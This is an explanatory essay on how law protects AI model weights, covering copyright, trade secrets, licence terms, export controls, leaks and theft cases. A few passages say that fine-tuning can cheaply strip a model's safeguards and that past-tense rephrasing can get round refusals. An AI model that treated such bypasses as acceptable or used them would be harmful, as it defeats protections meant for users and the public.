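# Legal protection of AI model weights and its effects on security and open release

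## What model weights are and what a legal right over them must do

Model weights are the numerical parameters that an AI model learns in training, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Producing the file can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Lawmakers have traditionally used intellectual property rights to protect assets of this kind, but most of the relevant law predates model weights. Lawyers at Sidley Austin note in Chambers' practitioner guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) that the core US intellectual property statutes do not define "model weights". Developers who want to control their weights therefore rely on copyright, trade secret law, contract and, in the European Union, a special right in databases. Governments have also used export controls, which restrict the sale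 or transfer of sensitive technology abroad.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery round will take, given the distance in kilometres and the number of stops. A very small network can do this by multiplying each input by its own weight and adding the results:

minutes = w₁ × distance + w₂ × stops

Before training, the weights hold arbitrary values, say 1 and 1. In the firm's records, a round of 4 kilometres with 2 stops took 20 minutes, but the network predicts 6. Because the prediction is 14 minutes short, a training program raises each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.02, w₁ rises by 0.02 × 14 × 4 = 1.12 and w₂ by 0.02 × 14 × 2 = 0.56. The network now predicts 2.12 × 4 + 1.56 × 2 = 11.6 minutes for the same round, which is 8.4 minutes short. The program repeats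 this correction across all the firm's records. If rounds take three minutes per kilometre and four per stop, the weights settle near 3 and 4. A programmer wrote the formula and the correction rule, but the program computed the final weights from the records.

Large models repeat this operation on a vast scale, in layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the answer on. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* defines weights as the parameters that set the strength of the connections between neurons. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page.

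The architecture is the design, expressed in code, for how the weights combine to turn an input into an output. In the courier example it is the formula, which is of little use without trained weights. With untrained weights, it gave 6 minutes for a 20-minute round. The two trained numbers are also useless without the formula, but the formula is much easier to obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, called trained weights valuable intellectual property because basic architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be far easier than training new weights. According to a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on how developers could secure weights, an outsider might even infer the architecture from the weights' structure.

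### Copying the file

RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who takes the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. According to RAND, an attacker who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

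Copying weights takes storage and bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the 5.6-terabyte version in about 75 minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that stolen weights could travel anywhere in the world "instantaneously", which overstates the speed for files of this size. RAND considers large file size a modest help to defenders, because very large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent.

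Size also affects what the law can do afterwards. Few people can run a model of several terabytes at home. In its 2024 study of open models, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A court order or takedown request can reach a data centre much more easily than a hobbyist's computer.

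### Closed weights, open weights, theft and leaks

A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, such as a chat page or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, with or without licence conditions. NTIA describes intermediate approaches, in which developers give weights only to vetted researchers or release components in stages so that problems can surface before access widens. "Open-weight" is a narrower description than "open source". *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components the developer releases, such as documentation, code, training data, weights and architecture.

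After publishing model weights, a developer can delete the file from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, but NTIA points out that people who have already downloaded it can go on sharing it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) adds that a developer cannot recall weights if someone later discovers a dangerous capability in them. Built-in safeguards are also unreliable, because users can remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples) at a small fraction of the original training cost.

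Weights can also get out against the developer's will, through theft, in which one party takes them for its own use, or through a leak, which is an unauthorised disclosure to the public. A thief who wants a competitive or military advantage has good reason to keep the weights private, which leaves few copies and possibly a single culprit to pursue. Leaked copies are as hard to retrieve as those from a deliberate release.

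### Five assets that lawyers often mix

An AI system contains several assets, and a right in one does not extend to the others. The table follows the account of US law in Chambers.

| Asset | What it is | Law that usually covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images and other records that the model learns from | Copyright in the individual works, often held by outsiders; a thin copyright in an original selection; trade secrecy and contract for the collection |
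| Training code | The programs that run the training and correct the weights | Copyright, as a literary work; trade secrecy while the code stays private |
| Architecture | The design that combines weights and inputs | Copyright in the code and diagrams, though probably not in the design; patents on some systems and methods; trade secrecy |
| Weights | The trained numbers | Trade secrecy and contract; copyright doubtful |
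| Outputs | The text, images or code that the model returns | No copyright without a human author; terms of service |

Chambers considers model weights unlikely to be patentable, because bare numerical values probably don't fit any category of patentable subject matter. WIPO's international guide lists weights as possible confidential information and applies copyright in machine learning only to the code. European law differs most on collections of data, where the sui generis database right protects substantial investment whether or not the contents are original.

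Weights are not entirely separate from training data, because models memorise some of what they train on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats the extraction of memorised passages as evidence that the weights encode them in some form. The US Copyright Office goes further and takes the position that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, though the paper finds no case law to support this view. A novelist may be able to claim that a file of weights contains a copy of a novel, but this would not give the developer a copyright in the file.

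Outputs also need separate treatment because a rival can train its own model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation, without access to the weights.

*The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an essay in The Leaflet on Indian, British and European law, argues that intellectual property doctrine has the least to offer on the most commercially important asset. This is a fair description of copyright, but it is less fair to trade secret law, which Chambers and WIPO both regard as available for weights as long as the owner keeps them secret.

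### Five questions to ask of any legal regime

A law whose definitions cover model weights may still not help the holder. Five questions show how the laws differ.

1. Does it cover weights? Every regime has a subject matter, such as original works, secret information or controlled technology. Weights are numbers that an automatic procedure produced, so they fit some of these categories better than others.

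2. Whom does it bind? A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Trade secret law reaches further, to people who acquire, use or disclose a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty, but Chambers notes that it gives no protection against independent development or reverse engineering. Copyright, where it exists, binds strangers as well, including people who have never dealt with the owner.

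3. Does it survive publication? Some rights depend on secrecy and others do not. Since nobody can reverse a release, a right that ends on publication ends for good.

4. What is the remedy? A court may order someone to stop using the file, award damages or have copies taken down, and in some cases the state can fine or imprison the offender. Damages are worth little against a defendant with no money, and an order to delete achieves little when thousands of unidentified people hold copies.

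5. Does it reach abroad? Files cross borders more easily than judgments do. US copyright is territorial and, as Chambers explains, generally does not reach copying that takes place wholly outside the United States. Export controls take the border crossing itself as their subject.

Legal regimes differ in whether they cover weights and whether protection survives publication. Trade secret law readily covers weights, but only while they remain secret. Copyright would continue after publication, if a court ever recognised it in weights.

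### Private rights and public duties

Copyright, trade secrecy and contract give the owner of model weights private rights. The owner decides whether to sue, settle, grant a licence or do nothing. It also has to find the defendant and pay the lawyers, and it keeps any damages. Developers remain free to publish their own weights, because the holder of a private right may give it up.

By contrast, the state imposes and enforces a public duty and collects any fine. The developer cannot waive the duty because it may fall on the developer. The 2025 export rule, for example, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere outside the United States, with exceptions that carried security conditions. A US company that wanted to store its own weights in a data centre abroad would have needed either the licence or an exception. The rule exempted open-weight models.

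Public duties also depend on which government is in power. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government had never enforced the rule.

The case for a public duty to secure models is that their theft can harm people outside the company. RAND observes that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and that national security adds the wider public's interests. A company protecting its own revenue will spend roughly as much on security as that revenue justifies. But if a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, much of the harm would fall on people who have no claim against the company and no say in its security budget.

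Some law has features of both kinds. Criminal statutes on trade secret theft let the state punish an injury to a private owner. Trade secret law also indirectly pressures owners to secure their weights, because it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. An owner who neglects these measures pays no fine but may lose the right.

### Four test cases

Four cases, with their facts held fixed, make it possible to compare the regimes.

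The departing employee is an engineer at a US developer of closed-weight models who has permission to work with the weights. The engineer copies the weights, resigns and takes them to a competitor, which starts to run the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that such access is common because preparing data and training a large model takes many teams. The engineer signed a confidentiality agreement, the competitor has money and a known address, and the weights have not become public.

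In the case of the foreign hackers, a team working for another state breaks into the same developer's network and copies the file to servers in that state. The hackers have no contract with the developer, and their government will not hand them over and keeps the weights for its own use.

In the public leak, an unknown person posts the file on a peer-to-peer network. Thousands of strangers in many countries download it before the developer notices. They have agreed to no terms, and some do not know the release was unauthorised. One downloader is a company that builds a product on the model.

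In the licence breach, a developer publishes its weights under a licence that forbids using the model's outputs to train a competitor. A company downloads the weights lawfully and then breaks that term, so the case involves no theft and no secret. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists the kinds of terms such licences contain: limits on commercial use or volume, acceptable-use rules, attribution requirements, and bans on using the model or its outputs to train a competing one.

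## Copyright in model weights

After a public leak, a developer needs a right that survives publication and binds people with whom it has no contract. Copyright does both, but in the United States it probably does not cover model weights. Three rules of US law make weights difficult to protect. A human author must have created the work, the work must show some originality, and its functional elements remain unprotected even if it passes those two tests.

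### Human authorship

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading US case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image and listed the AI system that generated it as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did an appeals court in 2025. Thaler had described the image as the machine's autonomous work, so the courts did not need to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

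The Copyright Office tried to draw that line in its 2023 registration guidance, which requires a human to have had creative control over the work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. For example, a user may ask for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, but the model determines the rhymes and the words. In a 2025 report, the Office said that with current technology even detailed prompts do not make the user an author, although a person can own a creative arrangement of the output or creative changes to it. Courts may disagree because, as Chambers points out, they owe such guidance no deference.

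The Office was discussing outputs, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the data and the training method, and an optimiser then sets the individual values. In the courier example, nobody decided that the weight for distance should become 2.12 after the first correction, and a large model has billions of such values. Henderson and Lemley consider the developer's control over these values at least as remote as a user's control over an output. Chambers also thinks weights are unlikely to be copyrightable, because training generates them.

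Developers' best precedent is an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A camera had formed the image, but the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. A developer could argue that choosing data, architecture and settings is the same kind of work. But the photographer's choices were visible in the picture, while a developer's choices show up in the model's behavior and hardly at all in any particular weight. Developers can expect training to reduce a model's errors, but they can't predict what value a given weight will have.

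### Originality

A work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a small amount of creativity. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), which concerned an alphabetical telephone directory. The Court held that the effort of collecting listings does not entitle a publisher to copyright, so a developer's spending on training does not make model weights original.

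Numbers can be original enough for copyright. In 1999 a federal appeals court protected a newsletter's wholesale prices for collectible coins because its editors had used judgement to arrive at each price. In 2004 another appeals court refused to protect a manufacturer's part numbers because the rules of the company's numbering system dictated the number for each screw. Weights are closer to the part numbers, because people design the training procedure and the procedure then determines the values, with some randomness from the starting point and the order of the data. That randomness doesn't help the developer claim copyright, because random choices aren't creative.

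Developers can also claim copyright in their selection of training data. A creative selection can have a thin copyright, which does not cover the contents. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets qualify. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything that a program can scrape from the internet is not a creative selection. A few thousand fine-tuning examples that experts picked by hand would be more likely to qualify.

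Copyright in a dataset would still not give the developer copyright in the weights unless the weights reproduced what was original about the selection of data. In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) provide some support for the idea that weights can do this. They treat weights as a compressed version of the training data and therefore as a copy or, more often, a derivative work (a new work based on an older one). On their assumptions, the training text of Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 230 times as many bits as the model's weights. They accept that a derivative work must itself be original, and leave open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author.

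Henderson and Lemley reject the derivative-work theory for most cases. A derivative work must be substantially similar to a particular original, but a training example may influence a model heavily or not at all. Nobody could recover the developer's selection of documents from the finished weights. Developers also have a tactical reason to avoid the argument, because authors who sue them over training data say that models contain copies of their works. A developer that called its own weights a copy of its dataset would support that claim.

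### Function and merger

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any procedure, process, system or method of operation, regardless of how it is described or embodied. Copyright can therefore cover a cookbook's wording but not the method for baking a cake. Weights have no wording and only set how strongly the inference software, the program that runs a model, counts each input at each step. Henderson and Lemley therefore see them as likely to be functional artefacts, which would leave them unprotected even if a court accepted that they had a human author.

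Under the related merger doctrine, courts refuse copyright in an expression if the idea behind it can be expressed in only one way or a few ways, because the copyright would give its owner the idea as well. In the courier example, merger would rule out a copyright in the pair of weights, because only weights near 3 and 4 predict the times well, and anyone who wants an accurate formula of that kind has to use them.

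Merger is a weaker objection to copyright in a large network's weights, because many different sets of weights do the same job. A programmer can reorder the neurons in a layer, moving their weights with them, without changing the network's outputs. Three neurons can be arranged in six orders, while for 1,000 neurons the number of orders has more than 2,500 digits. Retraining from a different random start also produces a network with different weights and similar abilities. Henderson and Lemley raise merger only against copyright in the inference software, where compatibility may dictate the exact code.

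Having many alternatives may not be enough for copyright protection. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that the menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet were an unprotectable method of operation, even though the designers could have chosen other commands. In 2014 another court protected parts of the Java programming interface, partly because its designers had had many options. The Supreme Court resolved the Java dispute in 2021 on fair use, the US defence for certain unlicensed copying, without deciding whether the interface was copyrightable. Weights would be an unprotectable method of operation under the Lotus approach. Under the Java approach, a developer would still have to establish authorship by showing that a person had chosen among the alternatives.

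### Replies to the case against copyright

The most serious reply compares weights to compiled code. A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. No human picks those digits either, and they are purely practical, yet a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code infringes copyright. Most of the cases that denied protection to functional software elements concerned rivals who copied one part, such as an interface, whereas someone who takes weights normally copies the whole file.

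Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a compiler's translation of something a person wrote, so the copyright in the original carries over. Weights have no such original. People write the training code, but the weights are not a translation of it, and the same code yields entirely different weights from different data. This is a good answer on authorship but a less convincing one on function, because object code is as functional as weights are and Congress protects computer programs anyway. If a court found enough human authorship in a set of weights, section 102(b) might not be a complete obstacle to copyright.

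Changes in how people write software could make the distinction harder to maintain. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. Object code compiled from machine-written source has the same authorship problem as weights. Guadamuz thinks large amounts of software may lack copyright unless the law adapts or existing rules prove flexible enough. If judges protect such code because a human directed the AI, developers will argue that directing a training run should protect weights too. The comparison is limited because programmers can read and rewrite AI-generated code, while no one revises weights line by line.

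Some developers adjust weights more directly. Researchers have trained models to take particular political viewpoints by collecting texts that express them, and others have developed methods for editing narrow behaviours in a finished model. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge these techniques but observe that they affect only some behaviours, while automated training produces most of the rest. A copyright would cover only the human changes, by analogy with the Copyright Office's rule on edited outputs. Even those changes may not qualify, because the editor usually specifies the desired behaviour and a program calculates the new weights. A small network whose weights an engineer had set by hand, using judgement as the coin editors did, would have a much better claim to human authorship, but it would still face the functionality objection.

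A developer could also write a short text and train the model to memorise it. Anyone who copied the weights would then arguably copy the text as well. Henderson and Lemley call this trick technically dubious. It also shares a tactical drawback with the dataset argument, since the developer would have to tell a court that models store copies of what they memorise.

Copyright in the inference software is legally more certain than copyright in the weights, but less useful. A thief or licensee can usually run the weights with another program, because developers publish weights in interchangeable formats. The code may also contain little that is original. *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships* (Drazdauskas, 2025) concludes that neural network code fails the copyright criteria when it only calls existing programming interfaces.

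As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights. Chambers, last updated in September, reports that no US decision had squarely established such a copyright as of mid-2026. Henderson and Lemley's conclusion is therefore a prediction, though well supported. The separate question of whether weights contain copies of other people's works has already reached the courts.

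### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

EU law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it expresses free and creative choices. The Court of Justice applied this test to graphical user interfaces in its 2010 BSA ruling (C-393/09). It held that EU software law protects a program's source code and object code because either can be used to reproduce the program, but doesn't protect the user interface, which can't be used that way. Ordinary copyright can still protect an interface that meets the originality test. The Court excluded elements dictated by their technical function, because when there are very few ways to carry out an idea, the idea and its expression become inseparable.

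The first part of the ruling gives developers an argument for protection, because weights are closer to object code than an interface is. Anyone who has them can reproduce the model with fairly simple software. The originality test is much harder to satisfy. An optimiser changes each weight to reduce a measured error, which is a technical purpose, and it has no personal style to express. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers wholly AI-generated outputs unlikely to have copyright in the EU, because the Court of Justice ties originality to human creativity. The same reasoning would exclude weights unless a court found enough human creativity in the choice of data and settings. Developers in the EU could also try to rely on the sui generis database right.

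The United Kingdom has an unusual rule that could favour developers. Section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works generated by computer without a human author. Under this rule, the author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. For an AI output, the UK government thinks this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. For weights, the natural candidate is the company that organised and paid for the training. The section's history also helps developers. Ministers said in the 1980s that they wanted people to invest in artificial intelligence with confidence, and they had in mind material such as statistical data and weather maps as well as creative works.

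A developer would first have to show that weights are a literary work, a category that in UK law includes computer programs and tables. It would then face a contradiction in the statute, because section 9(3) applies only to original works, and British courts now define originality as a human author's own intellectual creation, in line with EU law. A work with no human author can hardly qualify. The UK government doubts that a court would treat the section as meaningless, because Parliament plainly intended it to have an effect, but it concedes that without case law nobody knows what would count as an original machine-made work. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which their courts have also barely tested.

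Section 9(3) still appears to be in force, but it may soon be repealed. In March 2026 the UK government proposed to remove it unless evidence of its value emerged, having found little sign that anyone used it. Repeal would require legislation. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October to the responsible minister, a committee chair complained that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take on AI and copyright. The section is also untested, which makes it a risky basis for a developer's legal strategy.

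Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to grant copyright to people who use AI tools. In *Li v. Liu*, a court protected an AI-generated image because the claimant had determined certain details through prompts. The case did not concern weights, but a developer could argue that choosing data and settings deserves at least as much credit as writing a prompt.

### What copyright would add

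If a court recognised copyright in weights, developers would gain most when weights leak publicly. Liability for copyright infringement is strict, so a downloader would be liable even without knowing that the release was unauthorised. Each new copy would count as an infringement, and each loading of the file into a server's memory probably would too. A company that built a product on the leaked model would need a licence or a defence such as fair use, even if it had never dealt with the developer. US copyright in a work that employees create for a company lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, and no model is likely to stay valuable that long.

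Copyright would also let developers have copies removed without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a website that stores users' files is not liable for damages for their infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a proper notice from the copyright owner. A notice costs almost nothing and requires no registration. Because hosts have good reason to comply without studying the legal merits, notices can work even where the underlying copyright is doubtful. Meta sent some after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked in 2023. But if the user sends a counter-notice, the host generally restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues, and in that suit the owner would have to prove its copyright. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can also be liable for damages. Notices are of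 little use against copies shared over BitTorrent, which has no host to receive them.

Section 1201 of the DMCA also forbids bypassing encryption, passwords and other access controls on copyrighted works, and making or selling tools to do so. For controls on copying rather than access, it bans only the tools. These rules could matter for a developer that ships encrypted weights inside a phone or a customer's server. But if weights have no copyright, decrypting them does not violate section 1201 unless the same lock also protects copyrighted material, such as the developer's software. Exceptions also allow some security research and some reverse engineering to make programs work together.

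The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that it is not circumvention under section 1201 to persuade a model to answer a question it was trained to refuse, or to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Both acts arguably break a kind of lock, but Henderson and Lemley agree with the Office. They note that users can get past such safeguards by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense. An open-weight model has no lock to break, because the developer has already released the whole file.

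To sue for infringement of a US work, the owner must generally have applied to the Copyright Office and received a decision. The applicant has to disclose any AI-generated content that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. For weights, this might leave nothing to register. An owner that knowingly gives false information in the application can lose its registration. By statute, a refused applicant can still sue after notifying the Office, so a developer that wanted a test case could start one this way.

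Timely registration also makes statutory damages available, which the owner can claim without proving any loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total can be large when a defendant has copied many works. The AI company Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books. But a set of weights would probably count as one work, so the maximum award would be $150,000, about 0.2% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A developer suing a rich competitor would do better to claim its actual losses and the competitor's profits. Statutory damages might frighten some individual downloaders, but there could be thousands of them, and the developer would have to identify and sue them one at a time.

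### Contract terms that imitate copyright

Since copyright in weights is doubtful, developers impose contract terms instead. US copyright law may override these terms too, through pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law displaces state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright and concern the kinds of work that copyright covers. According to Henderson and Lemley, this rule can apply even to a work that has no copyright itself. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a state would defeat that purpose if it let private companies restrict their use.

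Most courts ask whether the state-law claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contract claim always meets this test. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and a buyer put them online. The listings were probably uncopyrightable, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. On this view, almost any contract claim survives, because the parties' agreement is itself the extra element. A developer whose weights have no copyright is in much the same position as the seller of the listings.

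The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court dismissed its contract claim because it sought to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with an AI company that owns no copyright in its model's answers but tries to stop rivals from training on them. A contractual ban on copying or modifying weights would be open to the same objection. The law is unclear in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many of the largest US developers are based.

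Apart from section 301, courts can also set aside state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. A California district judge, William Alsup, did so in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), after a data company had scraped public posts from the social network X. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to exclude others from them. The judge found that X's terms would also have cancelled the public's fair-use rights and restricted the use of material that nobody can own, such as user names. In his view, X was trying to create a private copyright system. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision, but if they do, standard licences for open weights will be vulnerable across the country.

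The terms that matter most to a developer's revenue are the least likely to be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the hardest to enforce, because they come closest to creating an exclusive right in uncopyrightable material and also raise competition-law problems. A ban on commercial use resembles a demand for payment, which many courts would allow, though it might fail under Judge Alsup's approach. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, are the most likely to be enforceable, because they concern privacy and public safety and the copying is incidental.

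Developers could argue that section 301 does not apply to their contracts, because it covers only the kinds of work that fall within copyright's subject matter. Henderson and Lemley know of no case that decides whether machine-produced text does. They expect courts to decide that it does, as they have for facts that appear in a book. But in 2004 the Eleventh Circuit treated ideas as wholly outside copyright's subject matter, so that state law could still protect them. If a court viewed weights the same way, as a mere method of operation, section 301 would not apply to a contract about them, and the developer's contract would be stronger because copyright did not cover the weights. Henderson and Lemley regard the 2004 decision as a mistake and hope that other courts will ignore it.

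Contracts covering closed weights are less exposed to pre-emption. Judge Alsup distinguished standard terms imposed on millions of users from an individual contract between two sophisticated parties. A developer's agreement with a cloud company to host its weights is the second kind. An engineer's confidentiality agreement also creates a duty to keep a secret, which copyright does not. Trade secret law rests partly on such duties and has so far avoided pre-emption.

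## Trade secret law and how secrecy is lost

Trade secret law protects information that is secret, valuable and guarded. Protection does not depend on who created the information or whether it is original, so the main objections to copyright in model weights do not apply. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because their technology has few other intellectual property protections.

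The main US law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, which gave trade secret owners a right to sue under federal law. It amended a criminal statute, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. WIPO's database of national laws contains the combined text. Most states have similar laws that owners can use alongside the DTSA. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets a minimum standard of civil protection that each member state writes into its own law.

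### What counts as a trade secret

The DTSA covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas and codes, however the owner stores it. A file of weights easily fits this description. *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?*, a US lawyer's guide (Gatto, 2026), lists model weights among the parts of an AI system that may qualify as trade secrets. The secret must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce. A trained model that the developer has not yet launched would meet this condition.

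The information must be secret. Under the DTSA, this means it is not generally known to other people who could profit from it, and they could not readily obtain it by proper means. Before 2016, the statute referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit. Under the new wording, weights that every rival AI company had obtained would no longer be secret, even if the general public had never heard of them. The EU directive similarly defines secrecy in relation to the people who normally deal with that kind of information.

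The directive adds that information can be secret as a whole or in the precise arrangement of its parts. This suits weights well, because only the full set of numbers in the right order is secret. US courts have reached a similar result for collections of data. Gatto cites *United States v. Nosal* (2016), in which a federal appeals court treated a database assembled from public sources as a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model in private could claim the altered weights as a secret, though not the original ones.

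Offering a closed-weight model to the public does not disclose its weights. The developer can also share the weights with a cloud company or vetted researchers without losing secrecy, if the recipients agree to keep them confidential. Putting weights on a customer's phone is riskier, because US and EU law both allow a buyer to take a product apart and study it. The EU Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for buyers who have a valid legal duty not to do so. A developer that ships weights this way therefore needs encryption and a contractual ban on extracting them.

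The second element is economic value that comes from secrecy, meaning the advantage the owner gets from keeping others out. High training costs help to show this value, but in AI it may not last long. Once a free open-weight model outperforms an old closed one, competitors have little reason to want the old weights. The DTSA also accepts potential value, so a developer could still argue that the old weights would help rivals study or attack its newer models.

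The third element is that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The law does not demand perfect security, and a successful theft does not by itself prove that the owner was careless. A suit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, shows the kind of measures owners cite. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, xAI said that it restricted sensitive material to a small group, required multi-factor authentication for cloud storage and monitored unusual downloads. It also had employees sign confidentiality agreements and, when they left, certificates confirming they had returned or deleted company material. Which measures are reasonable for weights depends on the weights' value and the threats to them.

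### Misappropriation and later holders

Trade secret law protects information only against misappropriation, which the owner has to show. Under the DTSA, misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Improper means of acquiring it include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one.

Defendants in disputes over methods often claim independent discovery, because two research teams can easily find the same training technique. This defence is hardly credible for weights, because a second training run would not produce the same numbers. A company with matching weights must have got them, directly or indirectly, from the original file.

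In the test case of the departing employee, the engineer is liable for breaking a duty of secrecy. The competitor never promised the developer anything, so its liability depends on what it knew or had reason to know. Under the DTSA, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it acquires the secret and knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing a secret is also misappropriation if the company knows or has reason to know that the secret came through a person who stole it or owed the owner a duty of secrecy. A company that receives several terabytes of a rival's weights from a new employee has good reason to ask where they came from.

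Liability can pass down a long chain of holders in this way, with each judged on its own knowledge, which can change over time. Suppose a start-up buys a model from a vendor who claims to have trained it, and the real developer then sends a letter with evidence that the weights match its stolen file. The start-up is not liable for its innocent use before the letter, but it may be liable if it keeps using the model. A warning letter is therefore an inexpensive and useful first step for an owner. Under a separate DTSA rule, people who receive a secret by accident or mistake are liable for using or disclosing it if they learned of the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by building a business around the information.

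EU law also covers a later holder who knew or ought to have known that the secret came, directly or indirectly, from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. It is more generous to innocent holders than the DTSA, which allows a royalty in place of an injunction only in exceptional circumstances. Under EU law, a court may let the start-up pay compensation and keep using the model if the start-up had no reason to know of the theft when it used the weights, an injunction would cause it disproportionate harm, and money would be a reasonable substitute. The payment cannot exceed the licence fee the start-up would have owed for the period in which the court could have banned the use.

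The directive also covers products that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A company that knowingly imports robots running on stolen weights is using the secret unlawfully, and a court can order it to stop. If the company offers the model only as an online service, the owner can rely on the general ban on unlawful use, which should extend to services according to the directive's preamble.

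Whistleblowers have some protection under both laws. In the United States, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU exception is broader because it covers revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest and does not require confidentiality. Even so, an employee who posted a complete set of weights would have trouble relying on it, because exposing misconduct rarely requires publishing a working copy of the model.

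### When the file becomes public

The best-known California case on internet leaks is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. Film studios protected DVDs with an encryption system called CSS. In October 1999, DeCSS, a program that could decrypt the discs, appeared online. The association that licensed CSS claimed that someone had extracted its secrets from a software DVD player in breach of the licence. Andrew Bunner played no part in the alleged extraction but republished DeCSS on his website. The association sued him and many others in December 1999, and a trial judge ordered them to take the program down while the case continued.

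The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an order would not violate Bunner's freedom of speech if the information was a trade secret. It sent the case back for a decision on that point, and in 2004 the Court of Appeal overturned the order. DeCSS had spread quickly to a large and eager audience before the judge acted, and the association had not shown that any secret was left to protect. Even if the first person to post the program had acted wrongfully, an order against Bunner could not make it secret again.

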